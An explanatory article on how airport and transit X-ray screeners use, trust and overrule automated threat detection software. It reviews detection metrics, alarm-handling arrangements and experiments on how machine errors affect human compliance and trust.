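# How X-ray security screeners accept, resist and share responsibility with automated threat detection

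## How screeners work with automated threat detection

Security screeners inspect X-ray images of bags and other belongings for weapons, explosives and other prohibited items, and decide whether each bag may pass before its owner enters a protected place. Airports worldwide screen passengers' baggage this way, as do some railway and metro stations, customs posts, prisons and sports venues. At many checkpoints, software now analyses the same images and marks areas that may contain something dangerous. Screeners then consider both the image and any alarm, which do not always match.

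Much of the research on how screeners respond to automated threat detection comes from a small Swiss group at the University of Applied Sciences and Arts Northwestern Switzerland and the Center for Adaptive Security Research and Applications (CASRA), which also supplies software to airports. The group mostly studies cabin baggage screening.

### From the belt to clearance or search

A passenger puts a bag on the belt and the scanner takes an image of it. A single-view machine produces one flat picture, a multi-view machine produces pictures from two or more angles, and a computed tomography (CT) scanner builds a three-dimensional image. The screener searches the image for guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items, then decides whether the bag is fine or may contain something prohibited. Many airports allow at most 15 seconds for the search and decision, according to *Effects of false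 alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025). Volunteers at a simulated subway checkpoint had 9 seconds in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026).

Cleared bags go back to their owners, while suspect bags go to secondary search, where another screener tests them for traces of explosives or opens them by hand. If the screener is unsure about an image, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), which sets out detailed aviation security measures, requires the airport to reject the bag or rescreen it until the screener is satisfied.

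Under the same regulation, screeners should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a stretch, followed by at least 10 minutes without images. The limit applies only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow, so a quiet checkpoint may lawfully keep one person at the screen for longer. In practice, screeners tend to rotate. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied a European airport where screeners moved between four checkpoint positions about every 20 minutes. The evidence for the 20-minute limit is thin. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, researchers know little about how performance changes over a spell at the screen.

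### What the software marks

Airports use two kinds of detection software, and they look for different things.

An explosives detection system (EDSCB in studies of cabin baggage) estimates properties of the materials in a bag, such as density and effective atomic number, which indicates what a substance is made of. It raises an alarm where the values resemble those of an explosive. European rules require it to work regardless of the material's shape or position. They also require an alarm when an object prevents the analysis, so an alarm may mean only that the system could not examine part of the bag.

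A prohibited-item detection system (APIDS in European usage) identifies objects mainly by shape. Its developers train a neural network on many X-ray images to recognise guns, knives, tools and similar objects. In a&s Adria's *Inside the Transformation of Airport X-Ray Screening*, Juergen Kappler of the manufacturer Smiths Detection describes the two methods working side by side.

Both kinds of system usually put a coloured frame around the suspect area, so they look much alike on the screen. Some CT scanners can colour the object itself. CASRA's *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023), which surveyed ten vendors of prohibited-item systems for the Swiss aviation regulator, found that most products do not show by default the software's confidence level or whether the detected item is a gun or a knife. A screener may therefore see the same red frame around an object that is almost certainly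 a gun and around a doubtful piece of metal.

Both kinds of system make errors because harmless and dangerous items overlap in the properties that the software measures. Some ordinary goods are about as dense as explosives, and some ordinary objects have outlines like a knife's. Designers have to set the alarm threshold somewhere in this overlap, and a lower threshold catches more threats but also stops more harmless bags. They usually accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer threats.

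All the vendors in the CASRA survey had ruled out systems that keep learning during operation. Almost every bag is harmless, so a system that kept adjusting to the bags it scanned might end up raising no alarms. Vendors instead collect feedback from airports and issue updates, which may need to be certified again.

An explosives detection system is also not designed to detect knives, so the absence of a frame means only that it has found no explosive.

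### Counting hits and errors

Every inspection has one of four outcomes. "Flagged" can refer to the machine's alarm, the screener's report, or their combined result.

| | Image contains a threat | Image is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Not flagged** | Miss | Correct clearance |

The hit rate is the share of images containing a threat that the machine, the screener or both together flag. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless images that they flag. Neither figure means much alone, since a machine that flagged every image would have a hit rate of 100%.

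Researchers therefore combine the two into a measure of sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which expresses how well a person or machine tells threat images from harmless ones:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A machine that flags harmless and dangerous images equally often has a d′ of 0, and a higher d′ means it tells the two apart better.

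Two simulated explosives detection systems in CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) show why it is useful to calculate d′, a measure of how well a system tells explosives from harmless material. One had a hit rate of 86% and a false alarm rate of 20%, the other 60% and 5%, but d′ is about 1.9 for both. The second system has a higher threshold for raising an alarm, so it stops a quarter as many harmless bags but misses 40 explosives in every 100 instead of 14.

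### Published performance figures

Multi-view explosives detection systems that meet the European C2 standard usually have published hit rates of 75 to 90% and false alarm rates of 6 to 20%. Most experiments with screeners simulate machines of this generation, but the figures are now dated. By 2021, according to CASRA, some multi-view systems with updated software had hit rates above 80% with false alarm rates below 10%.

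Figures for the CT systems that are replacing them are harder to find, and the published ones are more expectations than measurements. In 2021 CASRA reported that airports and manufacturers put false alarm rates at "possibly below 5%, at least in the near future". Four years later, Huegli and colleagues wrote of hit rates of 80% or more with false alarm rates of 5% or less, again without a measurement from a working checkpoint. The European Civil Aviation Conference's public list of approved equipment (ECAC, 2023) gives the manufacturer, configuration, standard and a date for each scanner, but not its false alarm rate.

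CT systems can also produce many false alarms. In 2013 the US National Academies reported that the CT systems then used for checked baggage had a high false alarm rate, and cited studies suggesting that screeners had come to expect every alarm to have a harmless cause.

In the 2023 survey, vendors of systems that detect prohibited items reported detection rates above 80%, and often above 90%, with slightly higher rates for guns than for knives. They reported false alarm rates from almost zero to 10%. Each vendor used its own set of test items, so CASRA treats the numbers as a rough estimate and warns against comparing them. Only two of the ten vendors gave a detection rate in the report's public table.

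### Three ways of dividing the work

An airport that buys such software still has to decide what happens after an alarm. The three main arrangements differ in who can overrule whom.

In **on-screen alarm resolution**, the screener makes the first decision and the alarm is only advice. The screener sees every image, looks at any marked area and decides whether the alarm is right. They can dismiss an alarm and clear the bag, or send a bag to secondary search when the software has marked nothing.

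In **automatic referral**, every bag with an alarm goes to secondary search, whatever the screener thinks of the alarm. The screener still inspects the images, because an explosives detection system does not detect guns and knives and misses some bombs. The screener can send additional bags to secondary search, but only that search can clear a bag with an alarm.

With **image on alarm only**, the screener sees only the images on which the software has raised an alarm. Bags without an alarm pass without anyone inspecting their images. The screener can overrule an alarm but cannot catch what the software has missed.

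These rules limit what the machine and screener can achieve together. Under automatic referral, a bag is searched if either flags it, so the joint hit rate for explosives and the joint false alarm rate cannot fall below the machine's own. When screeners see images only after an alarm, a bag is searched only if both flag it, so neither joint rate can exceed the machine's. With on-screen alarm resolution, the joint rates can be higher or lower than the machine's depending on how the screener treats the alarms, which is why most research on screeners' behaviour concerns this arrangement.

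The choice between automatic referral and letting screeners dismiss alarms has largely depended on queues. Most countries used automatic referral for explosives alarms in 2021, according to CASRA, but a machine that stops 20% of harmless bags creates more searches than a checkpoint can handle. Some countries therefore let screeners dismiss alarms on the screen. Computer simulations that CASRA cites suggest that at a false alarm rate of about 5%, an airport could search every alarmed bag without extra staff. If CT systems reach that rate, the practical case for letting screeners dismiss explosives alarms becomes much weaker.

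Airports also use image on alarm only for checked bags, but it is newer in cabin baggage. It became more practical once software could look for guns and knives as well as explosives. *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification* (Bielby, 2026) reports European approval of one such system for use this way with a CT scanner.

Arrangements may also differ within one checkpoint, depending on the type of alarm. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023), an explosives alarm leads to screening by an additional method, with an exception for some older equipment, while the screener resolves alarms from prohibited-item software. The same screener may therefore be allowed to dismiss a frame around a supposed knife but have to accept one around a supposed explosive.

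The term "automated decision" has two meanings in this research. In the Swiss airport studies, it means automatic referral, where bags that trigger an alarm leave the screener's control. In Zhou's subway study, it means image on alarm only, where the operator does not see the "safe" images. The two arrangements have opposite weaknesses, so a result that favours one does not support the other.

### Following the machine and trusting it

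Hit rates measure how well screener and machine perform together, but not how the screener used the alarm. To study that, researchers distinguish two kinds of behaviour, which *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) defines as follows.

Compliance is how often a screener reports a threat when the machine raises an alarm, and reliance is how often a screener clears a bag when the machine raises no alarm. Both measures include cases where the machine is wrong.

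A high compliance or reliance score does not necessarily mean good screening. A screener with 100% compliance sends every false alarm to be searched, and one with 100% reliance never catches a threat that the machine has missed. Ideally, a screener would comply with true alarms and dismiss false ones. Compliance typically fails through the cry-wolf effect, in which people ignore true alarms after experiencing many false ones. Too much reliance leads to omission errors, in which the screener and the machine miss the same threat.

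Compliance also includes decisions the screener would have made without the system. A screener who recognises a bomb unaided and reports it counts as complying if the system had put a frame around it. Studies differ in how strictly they define compliance. In their 2025 experiment, Huegli and colleagues counted it only when the screener also clicked on the marked object, because the screener might have been reporting something else in the image, such as a knife.

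A trust rating is a screener's assessment, given on a questionnaire, of how trustworthy the machine is. The 2025 experiment used 12 statements, such as "The system is reliable", each rated from 1 to 7. Huegli and colleagues describe the research linking trust to compliance as inconsistent. A screener may think poorly of a system and still follow its alarms, perhaps because a needless search does less harm than a missed bomb.

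### Threat image projection

Prevalence is the share of inspected images that contain a threat. At airports the real figure is extremely low, which makes screeners more likely to miss the threats that do appear. It also means that most alarms from even a fairly accurate machine are false.

Many airports use threat image projection, in which a computer inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the live image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was projected. If it was, the screener inspects the bag's image again without it. If not, the bag goes for further examination. The system records every hit and miss, and in the European Union a screener whose hit rate falls below a set minimum has to take extra training.

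Threat image projection adds fictional threats to the X-ray images of 1 to 4% of bags, and did so for 2.9% at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied. Projection and covert tests, in which people are told to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint, together bring the apparent prevalence of threats to about 2 to 4%. CASRA puts the figure at 1 to 2% for explosives alone. Experiments often use a much higher prevalence to collect enough data. Threats appeared in 24% of images in the 2025 Swiss study and 30% in Zhou's.

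The projected images are not always convincing. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated a sample and judged that about a third contained visible flaws or showed an unrealistic situation. The average hit rate on projected threats at the airport studied was 88%, and the flaws may have helped screeners get some of those hits. Even so, over four years and some 1.2 million projected threats, Buser and colleagues found that screeners who did well on projected images also tended to do well in covert tests. Scoring one person fairly took about 100 projected threats, provided that the images were hard enough for screeners to miss at least one in ten.

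## Why a screener may doubt a fairly accurate machine

When threats are rare, an explosives detection system with a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 7% classifies about 93% of bags correctly. A screener who works with it will still see far more false alarms than true ones, because 7% of the many harmless bags is far more than 75% of the few that contain threats.

### How often an alarm is true

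Positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true, depends on the hit rate, the false alarm rate and the prevalence of threats. True alarms come from bags that contain a threat, so they make up prevalence × hit rate of all bags. False alarms come from harmless bags and make up (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms gives:

positive predictive value = (prevalence × hit rate) / [prevalence × hit rate + (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate]

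Suppose the machine scans 10,000 bags and 2% of them, or 200, contain a threat. It marks 150 of these, but it also marks 686 of the 9,800 harmless bags. Only 150 of its 836 alarms are true, or 18%. The same machine gives very different results at other prevalences:

| Prevalence | Alarms that are true | Bags without an alarm that contain a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 59% | about 1 in 28 |
| 2% | 18% | about 1 in 180 |
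| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 9,300 | about 1 in 370,000 |

A prevalence of 12% is typical of an experiment. Huegli and colleagues (2022), for example, put a prohibited item in 12.5% of the images. Screeners at work see a prevalence of about 2%, counting projected threats and covert tests. The 1 in 100,000 figure for real threats is an assumption, used here only to show the scale. A machine that seems fairly convincing in a laboratory may therefore seem useless at a checkpoint, even with the same hit rate and false alarm rate.

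Overall accuracy hides this problem. At 2% prevalence, a machine that never raised an alarm would classify 98% of bags correctly.

A high d′ does not guarantee believable alarms. CASRA's experiment included two simulated systems with a d′ of about 1.9. About half of the alarms were correct for the system with a 5% false alarm rate, but only about 30% were correct for the one with a 20% rate.

An alarm is informative even when most alarms are false. It multiplies the odds of a threat by the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate, which for the example machine is 0.75 / 0.07, or about 11. If the odds were tiny before the alarm, they remain very low after it.

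### When a doubtful alarm deserves a search

Whether to search a bag depends on the cost of each possible mistake as well as the probability of a threat. A search is worthwhile when:

probability of a threat × cost of a miss > probability of no threat × cost of a needless search

*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) uses a more general version that also gives a value to correct decisions. The simple version assumes that a search would find the threat.

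At one threat per 100,000 bags, the example machine raises about 9,300 false alarms for every true one. Searching a marked bag is still worthwhile if a miss costs more than 9,300 times as much as a needless search, or about $93,000 if a needless search costs $10 in staff and passenger time. A bomb on an aircraft would do far more harm than that. A screener can therefore be almost certain that an alarm is false and still be right to send the bag to secondary search.

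If 82% of alarms are false and the screener knows nothing else about the bags, then under the cost rule the screener should search either every marked bag or none. Dismissing 82% of the alarms at random, to match the share that are false, would let through 82% of the threats that the machine had marked. The screener should treat marked bags differently only with further information, such as a look at the marked object.

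The main argument against searching every marked bag is that it would lengthen the queue. The cost rule counts every search the same, but once the search staff are busy, each additional search also delays the passengers waiting. The example machine would cause 70 searches for every 1,000 harmless bags, or 7%, which is slightly above the roughly 5% that an airport could search without extra staff. That limit depends on how long each search takes, so a computer simulation that CASRA (2018) describes combined 15 machine false alarm rates with three durations of trace detection.

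Without a limit on searches, the cost rule could require staff to search every bag. In this example, a bag without an alarm has about a 1 in 370,000 chance of containing a threat. At $10 a search, opening it would be worthwhile if a miss cost more than $3.7 million, which a bomb on an aircraft might easily do. But no busy airport can open every bag. A bag with an alarm is about 40 times as likely to contain a threat as one without, so it makes sense to start with the bags that have alarms. If there are too many of these, a screener can try to pick out the false alarms by looking at the X-ray images.

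### When a second look helps

A screener's inspection adds most when the screener and the machine make unrelated mistakes. If two detectors are independent in this sense and someone combines their evidence perfectly, their joint sensitivity is:

joint d′ = √(d₁² + d₂²)

Reaching this figure requires weighting each detector's evidence in proportion to its d′. The average difference between threat and harmless images is then d₁² + d₂², and the random variation has a standard deviation of √(d₁² + d₂²). Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives the formula.

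The example machine has a d′ of 2.15. A screener whose d′ for the same explosives is only 1.5 can still improve on the machine's result, because their joint d′ could reach about 2.6. At a false alarm rate of 7%, the machine alone would detect 75% of threats, the screener alone about 51%, and the two together about 87%.

In practice the gain is smaller, because an ordinary alarm is either on or off and does not show how strong the machine's evidence was. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best possible result with such an alarm and found that a simple formula comes close to it:

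joint d′ ≈ √(d₁² + d₂² − 0.3 × d₁ × d₂)

For the example pair, this gives a joint d′ of about 2.4, or a hit rate of about 83% at the same false alarm rate. The screener and the machine gain most from working together when they are about equally good. If the screener's d′ were only 1, the joint d′ would be about 2.2, hardly better than the machine's 2.15.

Zhou's subway experiment fits this pattern. When the machine was right 70% of the time, students using its simple danger-or-safe alarm scored about 70% higher on d′ than the machine alone, but only 11% higher when it was right 90% of the time. Each figure comes from just six people.

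Both formulas probably overstate how much a second look helps. The screener and the machine work from the same X-rays of the bag, so an object that is hard for one to classify may also be hard for the other. Meyer and Kuchar note that sharing information in this way reduces the benefit of a second look.

A screener's d′ is also less stable than the formulas assume. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested 31 certified screeners under two instructions, to decide as usual or to report threats more readily. Their d′ was lower under the second instruction, although there was no reason to think they had become worse at telling threat images from harmless ones. The usual formula assumes that the evidence varies equally among threat and harmless images, but in baggage screening it varies more among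 threat images, perhaps because some prohibited items are much harder to recognise than others. An alarm is supposed to make a screener readier to report a threat, so a joint d′ calculated this way is only a rough guide.

The screener also has to give the alarm the right weight. The strength of the evidence in an image is how much more likely that image would be if the bag contained a threat than if it were harmless. Under Meyer and Kuchar's rule for the example machine, compared with the evidence they would need without the machine, a screener should require about a tenth as much to report a threat when there is an alarm and nearly four times as much when there isn't.

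In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people usually adjusted too little to a good machine and too much to a useless one. Both errors lower the joint result, towards the person's own level when they trust a good machine too little and towards the machine's level when they trust a poor one too much.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested a way of measuring human responsibility and found a clear case of too little trust. Sixty students judged whether rectangles came from a longer or a shorter group, aided by a red or green signal from a machine. Students with a d′ of 1 reached only 2.0 when aided by a machine whose own d′ was 2.3, so they would have done better to follow its signal every time. Instead, they changed their threshold about half as much as they should have.

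The experiment shows that people can make a good machine less effective even when they get feedback after every decision. Screeners get no such feedback on most bags they clear. The experiment used rectangles rather than X-ray images, and 40% of the items were defective, so it does not show how often screeners make this mistake.

### What errors do to trust

The cry-wolf effect is one of several theories about how people respond to a machine that has been wrong. It is named after the fable in which villagers ignore a boy's true warning because his earlier ones were false. Huegli and colleagues trace the concept to work by Breznitz in 1983.

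They expected the effect to be stronger when the threat is hard to recognise. A screener has good reason to dismiss an alarm on an obviously harmless object. If the object is unfamiliar, the screener may have little to judge the alarm by except the machine's past errors.

People do not always learn to ignore bad warnings. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Meyer found that students kept responding to warnings that carried no information. The students found these warnings especially hard to ignore when the warning was part of the display they were judging. Screening software draws its frames directly on the image, so screeners may have the same difficulty.

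The cry-wolf effect concerns alarms, but a machine can also miss threats. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer separated compliance (acting on an alarm) from reliance (treating a bag as safe when there is no alarm). Compliance should depend only on positive predictive value, and reliance only on negative predictive value, which is the share of bags without an alarm that are harmless. Frequent false alarms should therefore reduce only compliance, and frequent misses only reliance.

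At a checkpoint, these two values are far apart. At 2% prevalence, only 18% of the example machine's alarms are true, but 99.5% of the bags without an alarm are harmless. Even if the machine's hit rate fell from 75% to 25%, 98.4% of the bags without an alarm would still be harmless. On Meyer's account, screeners may therefore dismiss many of the machine's alarms but rarely question it when there is no alarm. They would also be unlikely to notice if it started to miss more threats.

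Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task*, tested whether reliance and compliance are separate. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of nine digits, with a red or green cue before each grid. For some students, the experimenters varied how often the red cues were correct and kept the accuracy of the green cues constant. For the others, they did the reverse. Less accurate green cues did not reduce compliance with red ones, as Meyer's account predicts, but less accurate red cues did reduce reliance on green ones. When only 75% of the red cues were correct, the students did not rely on the green cues at all.

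False alarms may therefore damage confidence in the whole machine, while misses do not have the same effect on compliance. The students received feedback on both kinds of error, which counts against the explanation that people simply notice false alarms more easily. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of missing a target, and so stop relying on a machine as soon as they doubt it. Half of their images contained a target, which makes the result hard to apply to a checkpoint, where misses are much rarer and usually go unnoticed.

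*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) places more emphasis on what people think of the machine. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, such as a machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. People should also adjust their trust enough when the machine's performance changes, and judge each of its functions separately. A screener who does this might doubt a system's explosives alarms but trust its gun alarms, and might revise both opinions after a software update.

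In this account, low accuracy reduces trust, and lower trust makes people less willing to use the machine. If a screener has only one general opinion of the machine, false alarms could reduce both compliance and reliance. Lee and See argue that trust is fragile when it rests on one thing, such as the machine's record, and sturdier when people also understand how the machine works and what its designers intended. Screeners who know why harmless materials trigger alarms might therefore lose less trust than those who see only a series of mistakes.

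Trust is only one influence on behaviour. Lee and See list workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own ability among the others.

More trust does not always lead to better decisions. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports a face-matching experiment in which participants who trusted the software gained more accuracy from its help but also seemed more likely to accept its mistakes. On average, even they were less accurate than the software alone.

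Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguish misuse (relying on a machine too much) from disuse (neglecting or underusing it). They name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and often blame designers for setting the alarm threshold without considering how rare the threat is. From this point of view, a screener who ignores a machine whose alarms are correct 18% of the time is responding to a poor design choice. Raising the threshold would make the alarms more believable, but the machine would also miss more threats.

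A low hit rate may have the opposite effect to a high false alarm rate. Huegli and colleagues note that omission errors occur mainly with machines that rarely miss a threat, because people stop checking for misses. Screeners who notice a machine missing threats may inspect unmarked bags more carefully. At a real checkpoint, they would usually learn of a miss only through a test or an incident.

In each theory, many false alarms are likely to reduce compliance, but the theories differ on how the screener treats bags without an alarm. Meyer's account implies that false alarms do not change how a screener treats these bags. In Lee and See's account, false alarms can lower the screener's trust in the whole machine. The screener would then probably check bags without an alarm more carefully and may catch more of the threats that the machine misses.

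The two explanations also imply different remedies. If compliance depends only on the share of alarms that are true, explaining the errors to screeners should make little difference unless it corrects a mistaken idea of that share. If compliance also depends on understanding the machine, screeners who know why false alarms occur could respond differently from those who don't, even when the alarms are equally accurate.

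## Experiments with student volunteers on machine errors and trust

Zhou notes that most experiments on automated help in baggage screening have tested students rather than working screeners. Students are easier to recruit, and an experimenter can choose which images the machine gets wrong, which would be impossible at a working checkpoint. In a typical session, a volunteer views a series of X-ray images, each shown with a simulated machine's result, and decides whether each bag contains a gun or a knife.

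Many of these studies vary the machine's accuracy, the share of all its verdicts that are right. Researchers usually call this "reliability", which is easy to confuse with reliance.

### Marking the object or the whole image

Some early studies compared ways for a machine to show an alarm. Goh (2005), in *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task on Reliance*, compared a green circle around the suspicious object with a green border around the whole image. Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan presented a conference paper on the same comparison that year. The volunteers completed one session with the machine and then one without it, while a control group had no help in either.

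Volunteers made better use of the circle than of the border. With the circle, they gained more when the machine was more accurate, but with the border its accuracy made little difference. The border shows only that the image may contain a threat, so volunteers still have to search the whole image however accurate the machine is.

In the second session, volunteers who had used the machine did better than the control group, and those who had used the more accurate machine with the circle gained the most. Eye tracking showed that people with the circle spent longer looking at the target, so they may have improved by learning what it looked like. This is some evidence against the worry that automated help erodes a person's own skill, although two sessions cannot show what happens over years of work.

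A drawback of the circle is that it can narrow attention to the marked spot. This matters most with a misplaced alarm, where the machine marks a harmless object and the real threat is elsewhere in the image. Researchers have since studied this problem with certified screeners.

Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in visual inspection tasks*, tested 140 volunteers, 20 of them without help from a machine. The others used a machine of low or high accuracy. It either marked the suspicious object, reported a target without showing where it was, or let the volunteer choose either display or no help. Volunteers detected more targets and decided faster when the machine marked the object. Being able to choose brought no benefit. The more accurate machine led to better detection and higher trust ratings, but the experiment tested only two levels of accuracy, so it could not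 show how accurate a machine has to be before people trust it.

### Errors that people find easy

People may trust two equally accurate machines differently if the machines get different images wrong. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson studied this in 2006, after related work in 2004. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues summarise the results in *Some cues are more equal than others* (2020). Volunteers trusted the machine's ability more than their own when it had missed only difficult targets. After it had missed several easy ones, they trusted themselves more, even on complex images where the machine was right.

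The easy misses made volunteers more willing to report a target but no worse at telling targets from harmless items. A machine whose false alarms were all easy to recognise as false had similar effects on trust and self-confidence.

Volunteers apparently reasoned that a machine that fails at an easy task will also fail at a hard one. This reasoning works fairly well for judging another person, but it can be wrong for screening software. An explosives alarm on an ordinary food may look absurd to the screener, but the same system can still be good at detecting explosives that the screener would not recognise.

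### Advice from a person or a machine

If people judge machines and humans by different standards, the same errors should have different effects depending on whether a human or a machine seems to have made them. Madhavan (2005), in *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization*, tested this with a baggage task in which the advice supposedly came from a human or a machine, and from an "expert" or a "novice". Madhavan and Wiegmann published on the same question in 2007.

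Volunteers depended more on the "novice" machine than on the "novice" person. When the "expert" advisers made errors, however, volunteers followed the machine much less than the person. They gave machines higher trust ratings than people throughout, so their questionnaire answers did not match their behavior.

A later experiment had the opposite result. In *Advice Taking from Humans and Machines* (2016), Goodyear, Parasuraman and colleagues asked 24 volunteers in a brain scanner to look for knives in 64 images, half of which contained one. Twelve volunteers believed their expert adviser was human, and the other twelve believed it was a machine. Both groups received the same advice, which was right only 60% of the time. The adviser never missed a knife, but it recommended searching 80% of the harmless bags. Each volunteer started with $40 and lost 30 cents for every wrong answer.

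Volunteers with the "human" adviser became less willing to accept bad advice in the second half, and their ratings of its trustworthiness and reliability fell. They had started with higher expectations, rating the human adviser as more reliable than the other group rated the machine. Goodyear and colleagues had expected bad advice to reduce trust in the machine more than trust in the human.

The evidence for this reversal is weak. With 12 people in each group, the difference in the second half was significant only by a one-sided test (p = 0.040), which is hard to justify for a result that went against the prediction. A two-sided test would give about 0.08. Goodyear and colleagues suggest that the type of error may explain the conflict with the earlier work, which used both misses and false alarms. Together, the two studies do not show that people are consistently harder on machines, but they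 fit the simpler idea that an adviser loses the most trust when people expected the most of it.

The bad advice also made volunteers less accurate. Ten volunteers in a separate part of the study did the task without an adviser and were more accurate than either group that had one.

### Are false alarms worse than misses?

According to theories of trust, false alarms and misses have different effects, but the two are hard to compare fairly. A red frame around a hairdryer is easy to see, while a missed knife has no frame to draw attention to it. People may react more strongly to false alarms simply because they notice them more.

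Rice and McCarley (2011) tried to make false alarms and misses equally noticeable. Their machine displayed its verdict on each baggage image as text, and a second message then showed volunteers whether their own answer was right. Volunteers still performed worse and used the machine's advice less when it was prone to false alarms than when it was equally accurate but prone to misses. In a second experiment, the difference shrank when the machine's false alarms appeared as neutral messages instead of explicit wrong judgements. The wording of an alarm may therefore affect how much a machine's errors harm performance.

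Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, tried to repeat the finding and tested a possible explanation, that people prefer a machine that errs in the same direction as they do. A points system encouraged some volunteers to report targets readily, some to report them cautiously, and some to favour neither answer. Volunteers reported targets faster with the machine prone to misses, whatever the points encouraged. But the two kinds of error showed no general difference in their effects on accuracy or response times, and volunteers did not favour the machine that shared their bias.

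The case that false alarms do more damage is therefore weaker for baggage images than Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment with digits might suggest.

### When a false alarm looks convincing

In their 2020 experiment, Chavaillaz and colleagues varied how much the objects marked in false alarms looked like weapons. They tested 120 psychology students on 256 images, half of which contained a gun or a knife. The machine put a red frame around a suspected weapon and was right on either 72% or 91% of images. Half the students saw false alarms on objects shaped somewhat like a weapon, such as part of a roller that resembled a gun. The others saw them on objects such as a plastic box. Half of each group also read an explanation of why the machine might fail.

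The convincing false alarms harmed detection more than the obvious ones. Students who saw the convincing alarms had an average d′ of 2.14, compared with 2.57 for those who saw the obvious ones. The paper's abstract mistakenly reverses this finding, but its results and discussion sections report it correctly.

The difference came mainly from needless searches. The study's averages for d′ and response bias (how readily people report a target) imply that participants had a hit rate of about 90% when the machine's false alarms were convincing and 87% when they were obvious. Participants' own false alarm rates were about 19% and 7%. These are estimates from group averages, but the pattern makes sense because a framed object that looks like a gun is hard to dismiss.

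Participants also complied more when the false alarms were convincing (79% compared with 70%). Part of this increase came from accepting false alarms, so the group that complied more made worse decisions.

Even obvious false alarms may lead people to dismiss true ones. On average, 81% of the alarms were true, but the students who saw obvious false alarms followed only 70%. If they rejected every false alarm, they still dismissed 11 true ones for every 100 alarms, and if they followed any false alarms, they dismissed more. The experiment doesn't show whether they distrusted the machine or failed to recognise the weapon.

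Chavaillaz and colleagues conclude that a better machine stops making obvious mistakes, so the false alarms that remain are the ones that also fool people. These shared errors reduce the benefit of a second look. The experiment may understate the problem, because its "convincing" objects were not very convincing. In a pilot study, 38 volunteers gave them an average rating of 0.40 on a scale from 0 (implausible) to 1 (plausible), compared with 0.25 for the obvious ones.

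### What the machine's accuracy changed

The same experiment shows why compliance is hard to interpret when accuracy varies. Half of the images contained a weapon, and each machine made as many misses as false alarms, so 72% of the less accurate machine's alarms were true, compared with 91% of the more accurate machine's. Of the bags without an alarm, 72% were harmless with the less accurate machine and 91% with the more accurate one.

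| | 72% accurate machine | 91% accurate machine |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms that were true | 72% | 91% |
| Alarms that students followed (compliance) | 67% | 82% |
| Bags without an alarm that were harmless | 72% | 91% |
| Bags without an alarm that students cleared (reliance) | 77% | 85% |
| d′ of the machine alone | 1.27 | 2.75 |
| d′ of students with the machine | 2.23 | 2.48 |

Students followed the less accurate machine's alarms 15 percentage points less often. But someone who ignored the machine and judged every image perfectly would show a larger drop of 19 points, because fewer of the bags marked by the less accurate machine contained a weapon. The drop in compliance is therefore not evidence that the students lost trust in the machine.

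The d′ values are more informative. With the weaker machine, students did much better than the machine alone, but with the stronger one they did slightly worse than the machine alone, so on average they would have done better by accepting all its verdicts. *Measuring the efficiency of automation aided performance* reports a similar weakness in three experiments with a machine that was right 93% of the time. The experiments varied when the verdict appeared, how certain volunteers could be about the target, and how often knives appeared. Of the models the researchers compared, the one that assumed the least efficient use of the machine best matched the volunteers' performance.

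One reason may be that people underestimate how accurate good machines are. In the 2020 experiment, students using the 91% machine thought it was right about 71% of the time, and those using the 72% machine guessed about 62%. Errors by a machine that is usually right may stand out more and so seem more common than they are.

Trust ratings averaged 3.96 out of 7, and neither the machine's accuracy nor the kind of false alarm significantly affected them. This conflicts with the 2018 experiment, in which the more accurate machine received higher ratings, and with the earlier finding that easy errors reduce trust. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that the students may have known that a computer does not process images the way people do, and so may not have been surprised when it marked a plastic box.

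### Explaining the failures

Lee and See's account suggests that explaining why the machine fails could restore lost trust. The short explanation given to students in the 2020 experiment was that the software may mistake a harmless object for a target because the two look similar.

Students who read the explanation detected weapons no better and trusted the machine no more than the other students did. They were also slower, taking 1.59 seconds on average to report a weapon, compared with 1.37 seconds for the others. With the less accurate machine, they also took longer on harmless images, at 4.50 seconds compared with 3.54. Almost every bag at a checkpoint is harmless, so an extra second on each would add up. The one benefit was that, among students with the less accurate machine and obvious false alarms, those who had read the explanation found the work less demanding.

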